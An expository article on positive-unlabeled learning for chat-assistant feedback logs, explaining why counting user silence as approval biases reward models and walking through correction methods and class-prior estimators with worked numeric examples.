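# Positive-Unlabeled Learning When User Silence Is Treated as Approval

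## What a log of complaints records and what it leaves out

Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning for two-class data in which the only labeled examples are some members of one class. Medical records are a common example. They list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but usually not the ones a patient doesn't have, so a patient without a diabetes diagnosis may be healthy or may never have seen a doctor. Bekker and Davis (2020), in their survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, trace the name to the early 2000s and give online advertising as another example, where a click marks an advertisement as interesting but the lack of a click doesn't show whether the user was interested.

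A chat user who dislikes an answer may object, correct the assistant or rephrase the question, and the log keeps that message. Another user may dislike the same answer but close the window, leaving no complaint in the log. Anyone who trains a model on the log has to decide what the absence of a complaint means, and the simplest choice is to count it as approval.

### From a conversation to a label

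To turn a log into training data, an engineer pairs each response with whatever the user did next. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) note that every user message after the first may contain feedback on the response just before it. Following Don-Yehiya and colleagues, they sort complaints into four kinds: the user rephrases the request, says the answer was wrong, says it was wrong and how to fix it, or asks for something the answer left out. Complaints can be curt. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives an example in which the user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, and then has to write "I said YES or NO only."

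A conversation with ten responses yields at most nine labels of this kind, because no message follows the last response. A user who leaves content and a user who leaves in disgust therefore produce the same record. The software that scans the messages also misses some complaints. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, look for feedback in conversations that they had annotated turn by turn, it found about 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and about 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained it. A complaint the software missed and one the user never voiced have the same effect on the statistics, because neither produces a flag.

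Developers differ in how they treat responses that drew no complaint, and even some cautious ones count certain uncomplaining behaviour as satisfaction. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trains small models each night on their own work from that day, after a separate model has classified the user's reactions. Silence, a "hmm" or leaving without a word is classed as unclear, and the system learns nothing from it. Friendly words can also mislead, and the first version of the classifier mistook "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" for full praise. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) labelled coding-assistant sessions of its company's own software engineers as positive, neutral or negative, choosing neutral when in doubt. Yet it treated accepting a result and going straight on to a new requirement as implicit approval. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi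 and colleagues (2026) also default to neutral and discard most neutral cases, but they treat a relevant follow-up question as mildly positive.

The silence-as-approval rule labels every silent conversation as satisfied. Bekker and Davis call the general form of this rule the "closed-world assumption", a term from work on databases. They say the assumption is obviously false but often used, because it lets people apply ordinary two-class methods without change.

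These labels matter because developers use them to build reward models. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to predict how well a person would like the response. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as two stages. Developers first fit the reward model to people's preferences, then train the language model to earn high scores from it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the second stage for ChatGPT. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely. A wrong label in the log therefore shifts the scores, which changes what the language model writes.

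### Notation and two formulas

In PU learning, "positive" refers to the class that someone can label, whether or not it is desirable. In a log of complaints, the positive examples are therefore dissatisfied users, and the negative class consists of satisfied users.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Dissatisfied | The user's true verdict: 1 if the response failed them, 0 if not | D = 1 for 300 of 1,000 |
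| S | Complaint | 1 if the log holds a complaint, 0 if the conversation is silent | S = 1 for 60 of 1,000 |
| x | Features | What the log records about the conversation, such as topic and wording | not used |
| y(x) | Dissatisfaction probability | Chance that a user is dissatisfied, given x | 0.30 |
| e(x) | Complaint propensity | Chance that a dissatisfied user complains, given x | 0.20 |
| s(x) | Observed complaint probability | Chance that the log holds a complaint, given x | 0.06 |
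| π | Class prior | Overall share of users who are dissatisfied | 0.30 |
| c | Label frequency | Overall share of dissatisfied users who complain | 0.20 |

(Much of the literature writes y for the class itself, where D stands here, and a lower-case s for the mark.)

*Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) was the first paper to treat the mark as a separate random variable, S, and to state the condition that defines the field: P(S = 1 | D = 0, x) = 0. In a chat log, this means that satisfied users never complain. Since D is the user's own verdict, an unfair complaint does not break the condition. Peng and colleagues found that users objected when a model had rightly refused a sensitive request. Those users are dissatisfied, even if no developer wants to learn from their complaints. The condition does break when the software wrongly marks a harmless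 message as a complaint.

The first formula follows at once. A user is either dissatisfied or satisfied, so the chance of a recorded complaint is a sum of two terms:

s(x) = P(S = 1 | D = 1, x) · P(D = 1 | x) + P(S = 1 | D = 0, x) · P(D = 0 | x)

The second term is zero by the condition. In the first, the two factors are e(x) and y(x) by definition. Hence

**s(x) = e(x) · y(x)**

The log gives direct evidence only about the left-hand side. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, turns users' reactions into reward signals and ships a retrained coding model as often as every five hours. The reported gains include a 3.13% drop in dissatisfied follow-up messages. This is a change in s, and it could come from fewer unhappy users, from unhappy users complaining less, or both. The paper also reports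 a 2.28% rise in edits that stay in the user's code, which supports the first explanation because it does not depend on anyone complaining.

The second formula gives the share of silent users who are dissatisfied. By Bayes' rule it is the chance of being dissatisfied and silent, divided by the chance of being silent:

**P(D = 1 | S = 0, x) = y(x)(1 − e(x)) / (1 − e(x)y(x))**

*Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) uses this expression to decide how much weight an unmarked example gets as a positive one. If every dissatisfied user complains (e = 1), none of the silent users are dissatisfied. If no dissatisfied user complains (e = 0), the dissatisfied share of silent users is y, the same as among all users, so silence carries no information about satisfaction.

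### A thousand conversations

Suppose a service records 1,000 conversations. In 300 of them the user is dissatisfied, and one dissatisfied user in five complains.

| | Complained | Silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Satisfied | 0 | 700 | 700 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The operator sees only the bottom row. Treating silence as approval gives an approval rate of 94% (940 of 1,000 users), when the true rate is 70%. Of the 940 conversations used in training as successes, 240 (25.5%) are failures, which matches the second formula (0.3 × 0.8 / 0.94).

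The 24-point gap equals y(1 − e), the share of all users who are dissatisfied but don't complain. It grows as dissatisfied users complain less often. If only one in ten of them complained, the log would hold 30 complaints and the approval figure would rise to 97%, even though just as many users would be dissatisfied.

Silence is weak evidence of satisfaction in this example. The chance that a given user is dissatisfied is 30% before we check the log and 25.5% after we find no complaint. Silence multiplies the odds of dissatisfaction by 1 − e, which here lowers them from 3:7 to 2.4:7. A rule that treats a silent user as certainly satisfied instead lowers the chance of dissatisfaction to zero.

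Averaging only over users who gave feedback does not correct the estimate. If the log contains only complaints, the estimated approval is zero. If it also contains positive ratings, the error is smaller but can still be large. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, mention a deployed system whose ratings suggested a quality of 34% because unhappy users were more likely to rate, while a corrected estimate was 83%.

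The operator in the example knows that the 60 complaints came out of exactly 1,000 conversations. Bekker and Davis call this the single-training-set scenario, in which marked and unmarked examples come from one sample. A team that receives a folder of complaint tickets and a separate random batch of conversations is in what they call the case-control scenario, and it can't work out from the two files how common complaints are. Elkan and Noto stress this difference because the overall share of dissatisfied users can't be estimated without the complaint rate.

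### Logs of praise and copying

Some logs record only positive feedback. Wang and colleagues study one that records when a user copies a response. They write this event as Y = Y* · T, where Y* is 1 if the user liked the response and T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on that. Unlike a complaint log, this log can mark only satisfaction, so it is tempting to mistake silence for disapproval.

If one satisfied user in five copies the answer in the same 1,000 conversations, the log holds 140 copies and 860 silent conversations, 560 of which (65%) came from satisfied users. Treating silence as disapproval would put approval at 14%. The approval estimate for the same users, with the same opinions and the same reluctance to act, is therefore 94% or 14%, depending on which button the log records. The mathematics is the same with the two classes swapped, so a method made for one kind of log works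 for the other, as long as one keeps track of which class is "positive".

### Who complains

Everything so far holds for any propensity e(x). Inferring dissatisfaction from complaints requires an assumption about who complains, and Bekker and colleagues distinguish three cases.

*Selected completely at random* (SCAR) means that every dissatisfied user is equally likely to complain, so e(x) equals a constant c whatever the conversation was about. This would hold if an interface showed a "this was wrong" button to a randomly chosen fifth of users, offered no other way to object, and every dissatisfied user who saw the button pressed it. The complainers would then be a random sample of the dissatisfied users, and the probability of a complaint would be the probability of dissatisfaction multiplied by c. Most PU methods assume SCAR, but Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) say in *AUC Maximization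 from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* that it seldom holds in practice.

*Selected at random* (SAR) lets the propensity vary, but only with features that the log records. Suppose 100 of the 300 dissatisfied users had asked for code and 200 for advice. Code that does not run is easy to object to, and 40% of the first group complain. Bad advice is harder to identify, and 10% of the second group complain. This again gives 60 complaints (40 + 20) and c = 0.2, but two thirds of the complaints now concern code, compared with one third of the dissatisfaction. Because the log shows which conversations were about code, recorded data can at least describe this kind of imbalance. Kumagai and colleagues also require e(x) to be above zero wherever there are dissatisfied users. If people with some kind of request never complain, s(x) is zero for them however bad the answers are.

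*Selected not at random* covers the remaining cases, where the chance of a complaint varies with how likely the user was to be dissatisfied, even among conversations with identical recorded features. For example, regular users whom the assistant has let down many times are more likely than newcomers to be dissatisfied today, and more likely to have concluded that complaining is a waste of effort. If the log is anonymous, an analyst can't use it to tell the two groups apart. The identity s = ey still holds, with e(x) as an average over newcomers and regulars, but that average shifts whenever the mix of users does, so a propensity measured in March may be wrong by June. The complaints also over-represent newcomers, even among dissatisfied users with identical recorded features.

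The names echo an older classification from the statistics of missing data, in which values are missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with the data, missing at random if the gaps depend only on what was recorded, and missing not at random if they depend on the missing value itself. Bekker and colleagues point out that every PU labelling mechanism is "missing not at random" in this older sense, including SCAR, despite its name. The missing value is the user's verdict D, and whether it is missing depends on D itself because the log can record only dissatisfaction. In the running example, the log contains the verdict for 60 of the 300 dissatisfied users and for none of the 700 satisfied ones.

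Some standard corrections for missing feedback do not work on a complaint log. One common correction for uneven response rates weights each person who answered by the inverse of their chance of answering, so that one reply from a group that rarely answers counts as several. In a complaint log, satisfied users have zero chance of answering, so there are no replies from them to weight. The simplest correction that Morandi and Viswanathan consider fails for a related reason. It assumes that, within a given topic, whether a user leaves feedback is independent of whether the answer was good. They call that a strong assumption even for a service with both a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. With complaints alone, it is false in every topic where some users are satisfied and others complain.

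## If every dissatisfied user were equally likely to complain

One correction does work on a complaint log, provided that every dissatisfied user is equally likely to complain (SCAR). In that case s(x) = c · y(x), and therefore

**y(x) = s(x) / c**

Elkan and Noto's central result is that the chance of dissatisfaction equals s(x), the chance of a complaint, divided by c, the chance that a dissatisfied user complains. An engineer can estimate s(x) by training an ordinary classifier to tell conversations with complaints from silent ones, as if silence meant approval. If c = 0.2 and 6% of users complain about a certain kind of answer, then 30% are dissatisfied with it. Estimating c requires a further assumption or data from outside the log.

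The division makes sense only if the classifier's outputs are real probabilities. Logistic regression usually produces them, but many other methods produce scores that an engineer must first rescale to match observed frequencies.

Elkan and Noto tried the method on protein records. They used 2,453 members of a specialised database as the marked examples and 4,906 records from a general database as the unmarked mixture, which contained 348 hidden members they had already identified by hand. They measured success by the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the members and raises few false alarms. Dividing by c gave 0.931, compared with 0.947 for a classifier trained on all the true labels. This was an easy test, though, because about 88% of the members carried a mark, and few complaint logs will come close to that share.

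Since y(x) can't exceed 1, s(x) can't exceed c. If c is 0.2, no kind of conversation can draw complaints from more than 20% of users. A prediction of 35% from a well-calibrated classifier is evidence that c is higher than the operator thought, or that some dissatisfied users complain more readily than others. SCAR can be false even if no prediction exceeds c. *Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Liu, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) offers a formal test of SCAR, but the test assumes that the logarithms of certain density ratios are linear in the features.

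### What survives without the correction

If the engineer never divides by c, the classifier still ranks responses correctly from least to most disliked, because multiplying every probability by the same constant doesn't change their order. But the approval estimates are too high. With c = 0.1, a response that 10% of users dislike has an apparent approval of 0.99, and one that 90% dislike has 0.91.

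The distances between responses are also wrong. Many classifiers work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and the table shows how gaps on that scale change when c = 0.1.

| True dissatisfaction of two responses | Apparent approval | True gap in log-odds | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.05 | 0.999 and 0.995 | 1.65 | 1.61 |
| 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.99 and 0.91 | 4.39 | 2.28 |
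| 0.90 and 0.99 | 0.91 and 0.901 | 2.40 | 0.11 |

The gap between two good responses hardly changes, but the gap between a bad response and a terrible one almost disappears. When complaints are rare, the odds of a complaint are close to c · y(x), so the apparent gap depends on the ratio of the two dissatisfaction rates. That ratio is 5 for the good responses in the first row and 1.1 for the bad and terrible ones in the last.

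The ranking is also correct only with enough data. Suppose users dislike one answer 20% of the time and another 30% of the time. If every user gave a verdict, about 150 conversations per answer would make the difference twice its standard error. If only one dissatisfied user in ten complains, reaching that threshold takes about 1,950 conversations per answer.

For yes-or-no decisions, the engineer has to lower the threshold. If c = 0.2, a classifier that flags a conversation when the chance of a complaint passes 50% will never flag anything. Bekker and Davis multiply the threshold by c, so 0.5 becomes 0.1.

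An engineer can compare how well two classifiers rank users without knowing c. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random dissatisfied user above a random satisfied one. An engineer who has only a log can compare complaints with silent conversations instead. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, prove that this substitute puts classifiers in the same order, on average, as the true AUC. Its values are compressed because some of the silent users are dissatisfied. In the running example of 1,000 conversations, with 300 dissatisfied users and 60 complaints, a perfect classifier would score 0.87 instead of 1.

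### Counting each complaint as several

An engineer can correct the loss, the penalty that training is meant to minimise, instead of the classifier's output. The penalty on the classifier's prediction at x is ℓ₁(x) if the user was dissatisfied and ℓ₀(x) if the user was satisfied. If every verdict were known, the expected loss at x would be y · ℓ₁ + (1 − y) · ℓ₀.

If c = 0.2, each complaint stands for five dissatisfied users, four of whom said nothing. Those four are somewhere among the silent conversations, where they wrongly count as satisfied. The remedy is to count each complaint as 1/c dissatisfied cases and to subtract 1/c − 1 satisfied ones. A complaint then contributes

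**(1/c) · ℓ₁(x) + (1 − 1/c) · ℓ₀(x)**

and a silent conversation contributes ℓ₀(x). To check that this is right on average, note that a complaint occurs with probability c · y and silence with probability 1 − c · y. The expected loss is

c · y · [(1/c) · ℓ₁ + (1 − 1/c) · ℓ₀] + (1 − c · y) · ℓ₀ = y · ℓ₁ + (c · y − y + 1 − c · y) · ℓ₀ = y · ℓ₁ + (1 − y) · ℓ₀

which is the loss with every verdict known. Bekker and colleagues prove this for any known propensity, and SCAR is the case in which the propensity is constant.

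In the running example, the weights are 5 and −4. The 60 complaints count as 60 × 5 = 300 dissatisfied cases, and the 940 silent cases are reduced to 940 − 60 × 4 = 700 satisfied ones. Both totals are correct, although no user in the log is labeled as satisfied.

Multiplying the number of complaints by five to estimate the number of dissatisfied users also multiplies the noise. In repeated samples of 1,000 conversations, the number of complaints would have a standard deviation of about 7.5, so the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 38, compared with about 14 if every user gave a verdict. Another drawback is that some training software rejects negative weights.

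Elkan and Noto's own weighting avoids negative numbers. They enter each silent conversation twice, once as dissatisfied with weight w and once as satisfied with weight 1 − w, where w is the dissatisfied share of silent users. Under SCAR, c and s(x) are enough to calculate it:

w(x) = [(1 − c)/c] · [s(x)/(1 − s(x))]

In the example w is 0.255, as before, and 60 + 940 × 0.255 gives about 300. On the protein records this version reached an F1 score of 0.942, closer to the ideal than the score from simple division. It needs a separate classifier, trained first, to supply s(x). Bekker and colleagues show that if the weights come from the model still being trained, it can reach a loss of zero by classifying every user as dissatisfied.

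### A risk that needs no satisfied users

The same correction has another form, which much of the later work uses. The *risk* of a classifier is its average loss over all users. With π for the share of dissatisfied users, it splits into two parts:

risk = π · (average ℓ₁ over dissatisfied users) + (1 − π) · (average ℓ₀ over satisfied users)

The log has no sample of satisfied users from which to compute the second part. But all users together are a mixture of the two groups, so the second part equals the average of ℓ₀ over all users minus the dissatisfied users' share of it. Under SCAR the complainers are a random sample of the dissatisfied, and can stand in for them:

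**risk = π · (average ℓ₁ over complaints) + (average ℓ₀ over all conversations) − π · (average ℓ₀ over complaints)**

This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that for any fixed classifier, its average over repeated samples equals the true risk. It also agrees with the weights above, since dividing π = 0.3 among 60 complaints gives each a weight of 0.005, compared with 0.001 for an ordinary conversation.

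The first unbiased version, in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, 2014), worked only if ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ always summed to 1; otherwise an extra penalty remained. The popular hinge loss breaks this condition. In tests on pairs of handwritten digits where 90% of the images were positive, it led to error rates of about 10%, the same as calling everything positive. A loss that met the condition had error rates between 1.4% and 8.9%. Such losses are hard to minimise, because training can get stuck in a poor solution. *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015), by the same three researchers, removed the restriction by applying different losses to the marked and unmarked examples.

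The 2014 paper also analyzes what happens when the operator uses the wrong value for π. If the operator enters π′, mistakes about dissatisfied users carry a weight of 2π′ − π in training instead of π. If π is 30% and π′ is 15%, the weight is zero, and the classifier learns to call everyone satisfied. Treating silence as approval amounts to setting π′ to 6%, the share of users who complained. The weight is then −0.18, so training rewards the classifier for missing dissatisfied users.

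With a good estimate of π, the silent conversations can be more useful than a small set of verified approvals. Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, compare upper bounds on the error of the two approaches. Learning from n₁ marked positives and n unmarked examples has the tighter bound when π/√n₁ + 1/√n is less than (1 − π)/√n₀, where n₀ is the number of confirmed negatives used in positive-negative learning. With π = 0.3, 60 complaints and 1,000 conversations, the left side is 0.070. A team would have to confirm about 100 satisfied users to get a tighter bound without the silent conversations. These bounds limit the error but don't predict it, and they assume that the model is not too flexible.

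### When the estimate falls below zero

Large neural networks are flexible enough to overfit the unbiased risk estimate. The part of the risk that covers satisfied users is an average of penalties, so its true value can't be negative. But its estimate is the difference between two averages, which can be negative.

Suppose a network memorises the 60 conversations with complaints, giving each a 99.995% chance of dissatisfaction and each silent conversation a chance near zero. Under the logarithmic loss, ℓ₀ is then about 10 for every complaint and about 0 for everything else. Its average over all 1,000 conversations is 0.6, while π times its average over the complaints is 3. The estimated loss on satisfied users is 0.6 − 3 = −2.4, and it falls further as the predicted chance for the complaints approaches 100%. The network now classifies every silent conversation in the training data as satisfied,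 which is the rule the correction was meant to replace.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, put a floor under this part:

**risk = π · (average ℓ₁ over complaints) + max{0, (average ℓ₀ over all conversations) − π · (average ℓ₀ over complaints)}**

Once the second part reaches zero, the model can no longer lower the loss by becoming more certain about the memorised complaints. In practice, the algorithm trains on small batches and, when the second part falls below zero in one, takes a step that raises it again. Replacing negative values with zero makes the estimate too high on average, but this bias shrinks exponentially as the data grow.

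They demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits, with 100 marked even digits and 59,900 unmarked images. A network trained on the unbiased risk started with a lower test loss than one trained on 100 even and 50 odd labeled digits, but finished with a higher one. The non-negative version finished with the lowest loss of the three. With 1,000 marked examples and deeper networks, the unbiased version overfitted on all four datasets they tried, and the floor fixed it. Simple linear models rarely need the floor. A floor of zero is still too low whenever some satisfied users' conversations look like those of dissatisfied users, because the true loss on satisfied users is then above zero.

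Later work supports the link to flexible models. *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (2026) compares a related method with and without a similar floor, and finds that the floor has little effect on many tabular datasets but brings larger gains on images. Researchers still disagree about the best correction. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026) suggests taking the absolute value of any part that might turn negative, while *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) calls such truncation ad hoc and proposes a smoother substitute. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) builds on the unbiased risk to fit a language model to individual users.

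### One sample or two

The formulas above average ℓ₀ over *all* conversations, including those with complaints. This is easy to miss because many PU methods assume two samples (the case-control scenario), where the unmarked examples are typical of the whole population. A chat log is one sample (the single-training-set scenario), and its silent conversations are not typical of all conversations.

If an engineer gives a two-sample method only the silent conversations, the method subtracts too much. In the example, it subtracts a 30% share of dissatisfied users from a pool that contains only 25.5%. The error grows as more users complain, because each complaint takes another dissatisfied user out of the pool. Wang, Wu and colleagues observed this in image tests, where two-sample methods applied to one-sample data got worse as the number of marked examples rose.

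They fix this by putting the marked examples back into the pool when computing the average of ℓ₀. For a chat log, this means using all 1,000 conversations, which restores the weights of 5 and −4. On one task built from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the fix raised the unbiased method's accuracy from 80.2% to 85.9% and the non-negative method's from 82.0% to 85.5%. On a harder task from the same photographs, the unbiased method rose from 66.2% to 77.2% and the non-negative method from 74.3% to 77.7%. Most of the non-negative method's advantage in these two tests therefore came from the mishandled pool. The tests may understate the value of the floor, because the researchers kept the version of each network that did best on held-out data, a form of early stopping that also limits overfitting.

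## What fixes the share of dissatisfied users who complain

Every correction in the last section needs either c or π. Within a single log, either one determines the other, because c = P(S = 1)/π and the operator can calculate the complaint rate, P(S = 1), from the log. The silence-as-approval rule sets π equal to that rate, so it is SCAR with c = 1.

A log of complaints can't show whether that value is right. As Bekker and Davis explain, unmarked examples may be common because there are few positives or because few positives receive a mark. Suppose one service has 60 dissatisfied users who all complain, and another has 300, of whom one in five complains. Both logs contain 60 complaints. If users of the second service are five times as likely to be dissatisfied in every kind of conversation, the two logs also match in which topics and wordings draw complaints. More conversations would make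 the estimate of s(x) more precise, but c would still not be identifiable, because s(x) is the product of c and y(x), and doubling one while halving the other leaves it unchanged.

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, make the same argument by changing which examples belong to each class. In the running example, 240 of the 300 dissatisfied users are silent. If we pick 150 of those 240 at random and count them as satisfied, π becomes 15% and c becomes 0.4. This new division fits the log as well as the true one does, because the log contains no confirmed satisfied users to compare the 150 with.

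### The range that the data allow

Under SCAR, s(x) can't exceed c, so the highest complaint probability for any kind of conversation is a lower limit on c:

**max s(x) ≤ c ≤ 1**

Dividing P(S = 1) by these limits gives the range for π:

**P(S = 1) ≤ π ≤ P(S = 1) / max s(x)**

Suppose the 1,000 conversations in the running example are of three kinds.

| Kind of conversation | Number | Dissatisfied (not recorded) | Complaints | Complaint rate |
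|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant returned an empty reply | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Summary of a document | 400 | 200 | 40 | 10% |
| Translation | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 60 | 6% |

The highest complaint rate is 20%, so c is between 0.2 and 1, π is between 6% and 30%, and the satisfaction rate is between 70% and 94%. SCAR alone can't narrow these ranges, because for any c in its range, s(x)/c is a valid probability for every kind of conversation.

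The upper limit on π depends on how finely the operator can sort conversations. An operator who records neither whether replies were empty nor what users asked for sees only the overall rate of 6%, so π could be anything from 6% to 100%. Separating out the empty replies lowers the upper limit to 30%.

Sorting too finely causes a different problem, because small groups can have high complaint rates by luck. If there are 20 groups of ten conversations, every user is dissatisfied, and c = 0.2, the chance that at least one group contains four or more complaints is about 92%. An operator who took that group's rate of 40% as the lower limit on c would conclude that π is at most 15%, half its true value.

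### Four assumptions that pick one value

To get a single value, researchers add an assumption about how the two classes are distributed. Bekker and colleagues list four such assumptions, from strongest to weakest, and note that all of them attribute as many missing marks as possible to a low label frequency. This gives the lowest c and the highest π that the data allow, which in the example are 0.2 and 30%. Treating silence as approval instead gives the highest c and the lowest π.

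*Non-overlapping classes* is the strongest assumption. It means that two users with identical recorded conversations always agree on whether the answer failed them, so every y(x) is 0 or 1 and every complaint rate is 0 or c. Under SCAR, the example log violates this assumption because empty replies and summaries have different, nonzero complaint rates.

*A region where everyone is dissatisfied*, also called an anchor set or positive subdomain, is a kind of conversation, defined by a few recorded features, that always fails the user. Finding c this way requires one such region, and the classes can overlap elsewhere. In the example, the region is empty replies. Everyone who receives one is dissatisfied, including the users who stay silent, so the complaint rate in that region is exactly c.

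*A function that selects only dissatisfied cases* removes the need to define the region by a few features. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) introduced this condition, which requires the function to be zero for every satisfied user and above zero for some dissatisfied ones. The function might be a score that combines the wording, length and timing of a conversation, and nobody has to identify what the high-scoring conversations have in common.

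*Irreducibility* is the weakest of the four. It means that no fraction of the satisfied users, however chosen, has conversations distributed exactly like those of the dissatisfied users. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, show that this is equivalent to y(x) coming arbitrarily close to 1, without necessarily reaching it. If 90% of users are dissatisfied after waiting one minute for a reply, 99% after two, 99.9% after three, and so on, the condition holds even though some users are satisfied at every waiting time. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives a similar case where the two classes follow bell curves with different centres. The curves overlap everywhere, but if the positive curve is at least as wide as the negative one, almost everyone far enough out on one side is positive.

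The weaker assumption is more plausible but makes estimation harder, since the informative conversations may be extremely rare. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that an estimate can approach the truth arbitrarily slowly under irreducibility alone. With an anchor set, the error can shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. An operator also can't check irreducibility directly. *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) points out that this would require a sample of the unobserved class, which here means satisfied users.

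### How the estimators work

To estimate c, Elkan and Noto train a classifier on part of the log to predict complaints, apply it to the complaints in the rest, and average the predicted probabilities. If the classes don't overlap, every complaint comes from a conversation with y(x) = 1 and s(x) = c, so the average is c. In an artificial example with only 20 held-out marked cases, their estimate was 0.1928 and the true value was 0.2.

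Overlap makes this estimate of c too low. In the log above, a perfect classifier would predict a complaint probability of 0.2 for the 20 complaints about empty replies and 0.1 for the 40 about summaries. The average is 0.133, which gives π = 45% instead of 30%. This average also implies that 150% of the users who received empty replies were dissatisfied. More data wouldn't help, as Ramaswamy and colleagues note, because the method is exact only without overlap. Elkan and Noto also considered using the highest predicted probability, which would be correct here, but preferred the average because a single prediction is much noisier.

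Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Estimating the Class Prior in Positive and Unlabeled Data*, look for the highest complaint rate in a way that guards against luck. Their method, TIcE (Tree Induction for c Estimation), works as follows:

1. Divide the log at random into five parts, and use one for searching and the other four for measuring.
2. On the search part, grow a decision tree, which splits the conversations by one feature at a time, to find groups with many complaints.
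3. Measure the complaint rate of each group on the other four parts, and subtract a margin for chance.
4. Keep the highest result, repeat with each of the other parts as the search part, and average the five results.

The margin is √(c(1 − c)(1 − δ)/(δT)), where T is the number of conversations in the group and δ is a tolerance for error that depends on the size of the log. Because the margin depends on c, the procedure runs twice, first with c = 0.5 and then with the estimate from the first run.

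Suppose the tree isolates the empty replies and complaints arrive exactly at the expected rate. Of the 100 empty replies, 80 are in the measuring parts, and δ is 0.24. The first margin, 0.10, gives c = 0.10. The second, 0.06, gives c = 0.14 and π = 43%. With 100,000 conversations in the same proportions, the estimates would be c = 0.174 and π = 34%. In a small log, the margin for chance therefore makes users look considerably less satisfied than they are.

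Bekker and Davis tested TIcE on 11 datasets, keeping between 10% and 90% of the marks at random. Its estimates of π were off by 9 percentage points on average, compared with 27 for Elkan and Noto's method and 10 for Ramaswamy and colleagues' KM2. KM2 looks for the largest π that doesn't imply more dissatisfied users in any group than the group has users. In the example, a third of complaints concern empty replies, so π = 40% would require 133 dissatisfied users with empty replies, but only 100 users received one. KM2 was usually the most accurate method, but when marks were scarce, as they are in most complaint logs, it sometimes gave estimates much too close to 50%.

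The method of Garg and colleagues, *Best Bin Estimation*, works with the scores of any classifier trained to separate complaints from other conversations. For each threshold, it divides the share of all conversations that score above the threshold by the share of complaints that do. Under SCAR, complaints are typical of dissatisfied users, so this ratio equals

π + (1 − π) · (share of satisfied users above the threshold) / (share of dissatisfied users above it)

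The second term can't be negative, so the lowest ratio is the best estimate of π. If only empty replies score above the threshold, they make up 10% of conversations and 33% of complaints, and the ratio is 0.30. This ratio equals π because no satisfied user received an empty reply. A lower threshold that also includes summaries gives 50% divided by 100%, or 0.50. A very high threshold leaves too few complaints to measure the ratio well, so the algorithm adds a margin for error to each ratio and chooses the threshold with the lowest total.

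In tests where half of the unmarked examples were positive, Best Bin Estimation was off by about 1 percentage point on film reviews, compared with 12 for Elkan and Noto's method. On photographs of cats and dogs it was off by 18 points, compared with 23. For both methods, the researchers decided when to stop training by using the true labels, which an operator doesn't have. A longer procedure, which alternates between estimating the share and setting aside the unmarked examples that look most positive, didn't need the true labels and was off by about 1 point on the reviews and 8 on the photographs. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses Best Bin Estimation to estimate the share of positives for preference training.

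### When no kind of conversation fails everyone

A chat log records what users typed but not everything they wanted, so even the worst kind of conversation may satisfy someone. Suppose the service cuts some replies off midway instead of returning them empty. Of the 200 users with cut-off replies, 150 are dissatisfied and 50 had already read what they needed. Of the 300 users who asked for summaries, 150 are dissatisfied. All 500 users with translations are satisfied. As before, π = 30% and c = 0.2. The cut-off replies and the summaries draw 30 complaints each, so the highest complaint rate in any group is now 30 out of 200, or 15%.

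An estimator that takes the highest complaint rate as c gets 0.15, and so π = 40%. Zhu and colleagues prove that the highest dissatisfaction probability equals the true share of dissatisfied users divided by the estimated share, which here is 30%/40% = 0.75. Sampling error aside, the estimate of π can therefore be too high but not too low. They expect this problem wherever the features never make the outcome certain, as in one of their examples, a seller predicting purchases from demographic data.

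Yao and colleagues express the error as (1 − π)β, where β is the largest fraction of satisfied users whose conversations are distributed like those of dissatisfied users. In the example, the dissatisfied users are split evenly between cut-off replies and summaries. All 50 satisfied users with cut-off replies and 50 of those with summaries form a group with the same even split. The estimator counts these 100 users as dissatisfied. They are a seventh of the 700 satisfied users, so β is 1/7 and the error is 0.7 × 1/7, or 10 percentage points.

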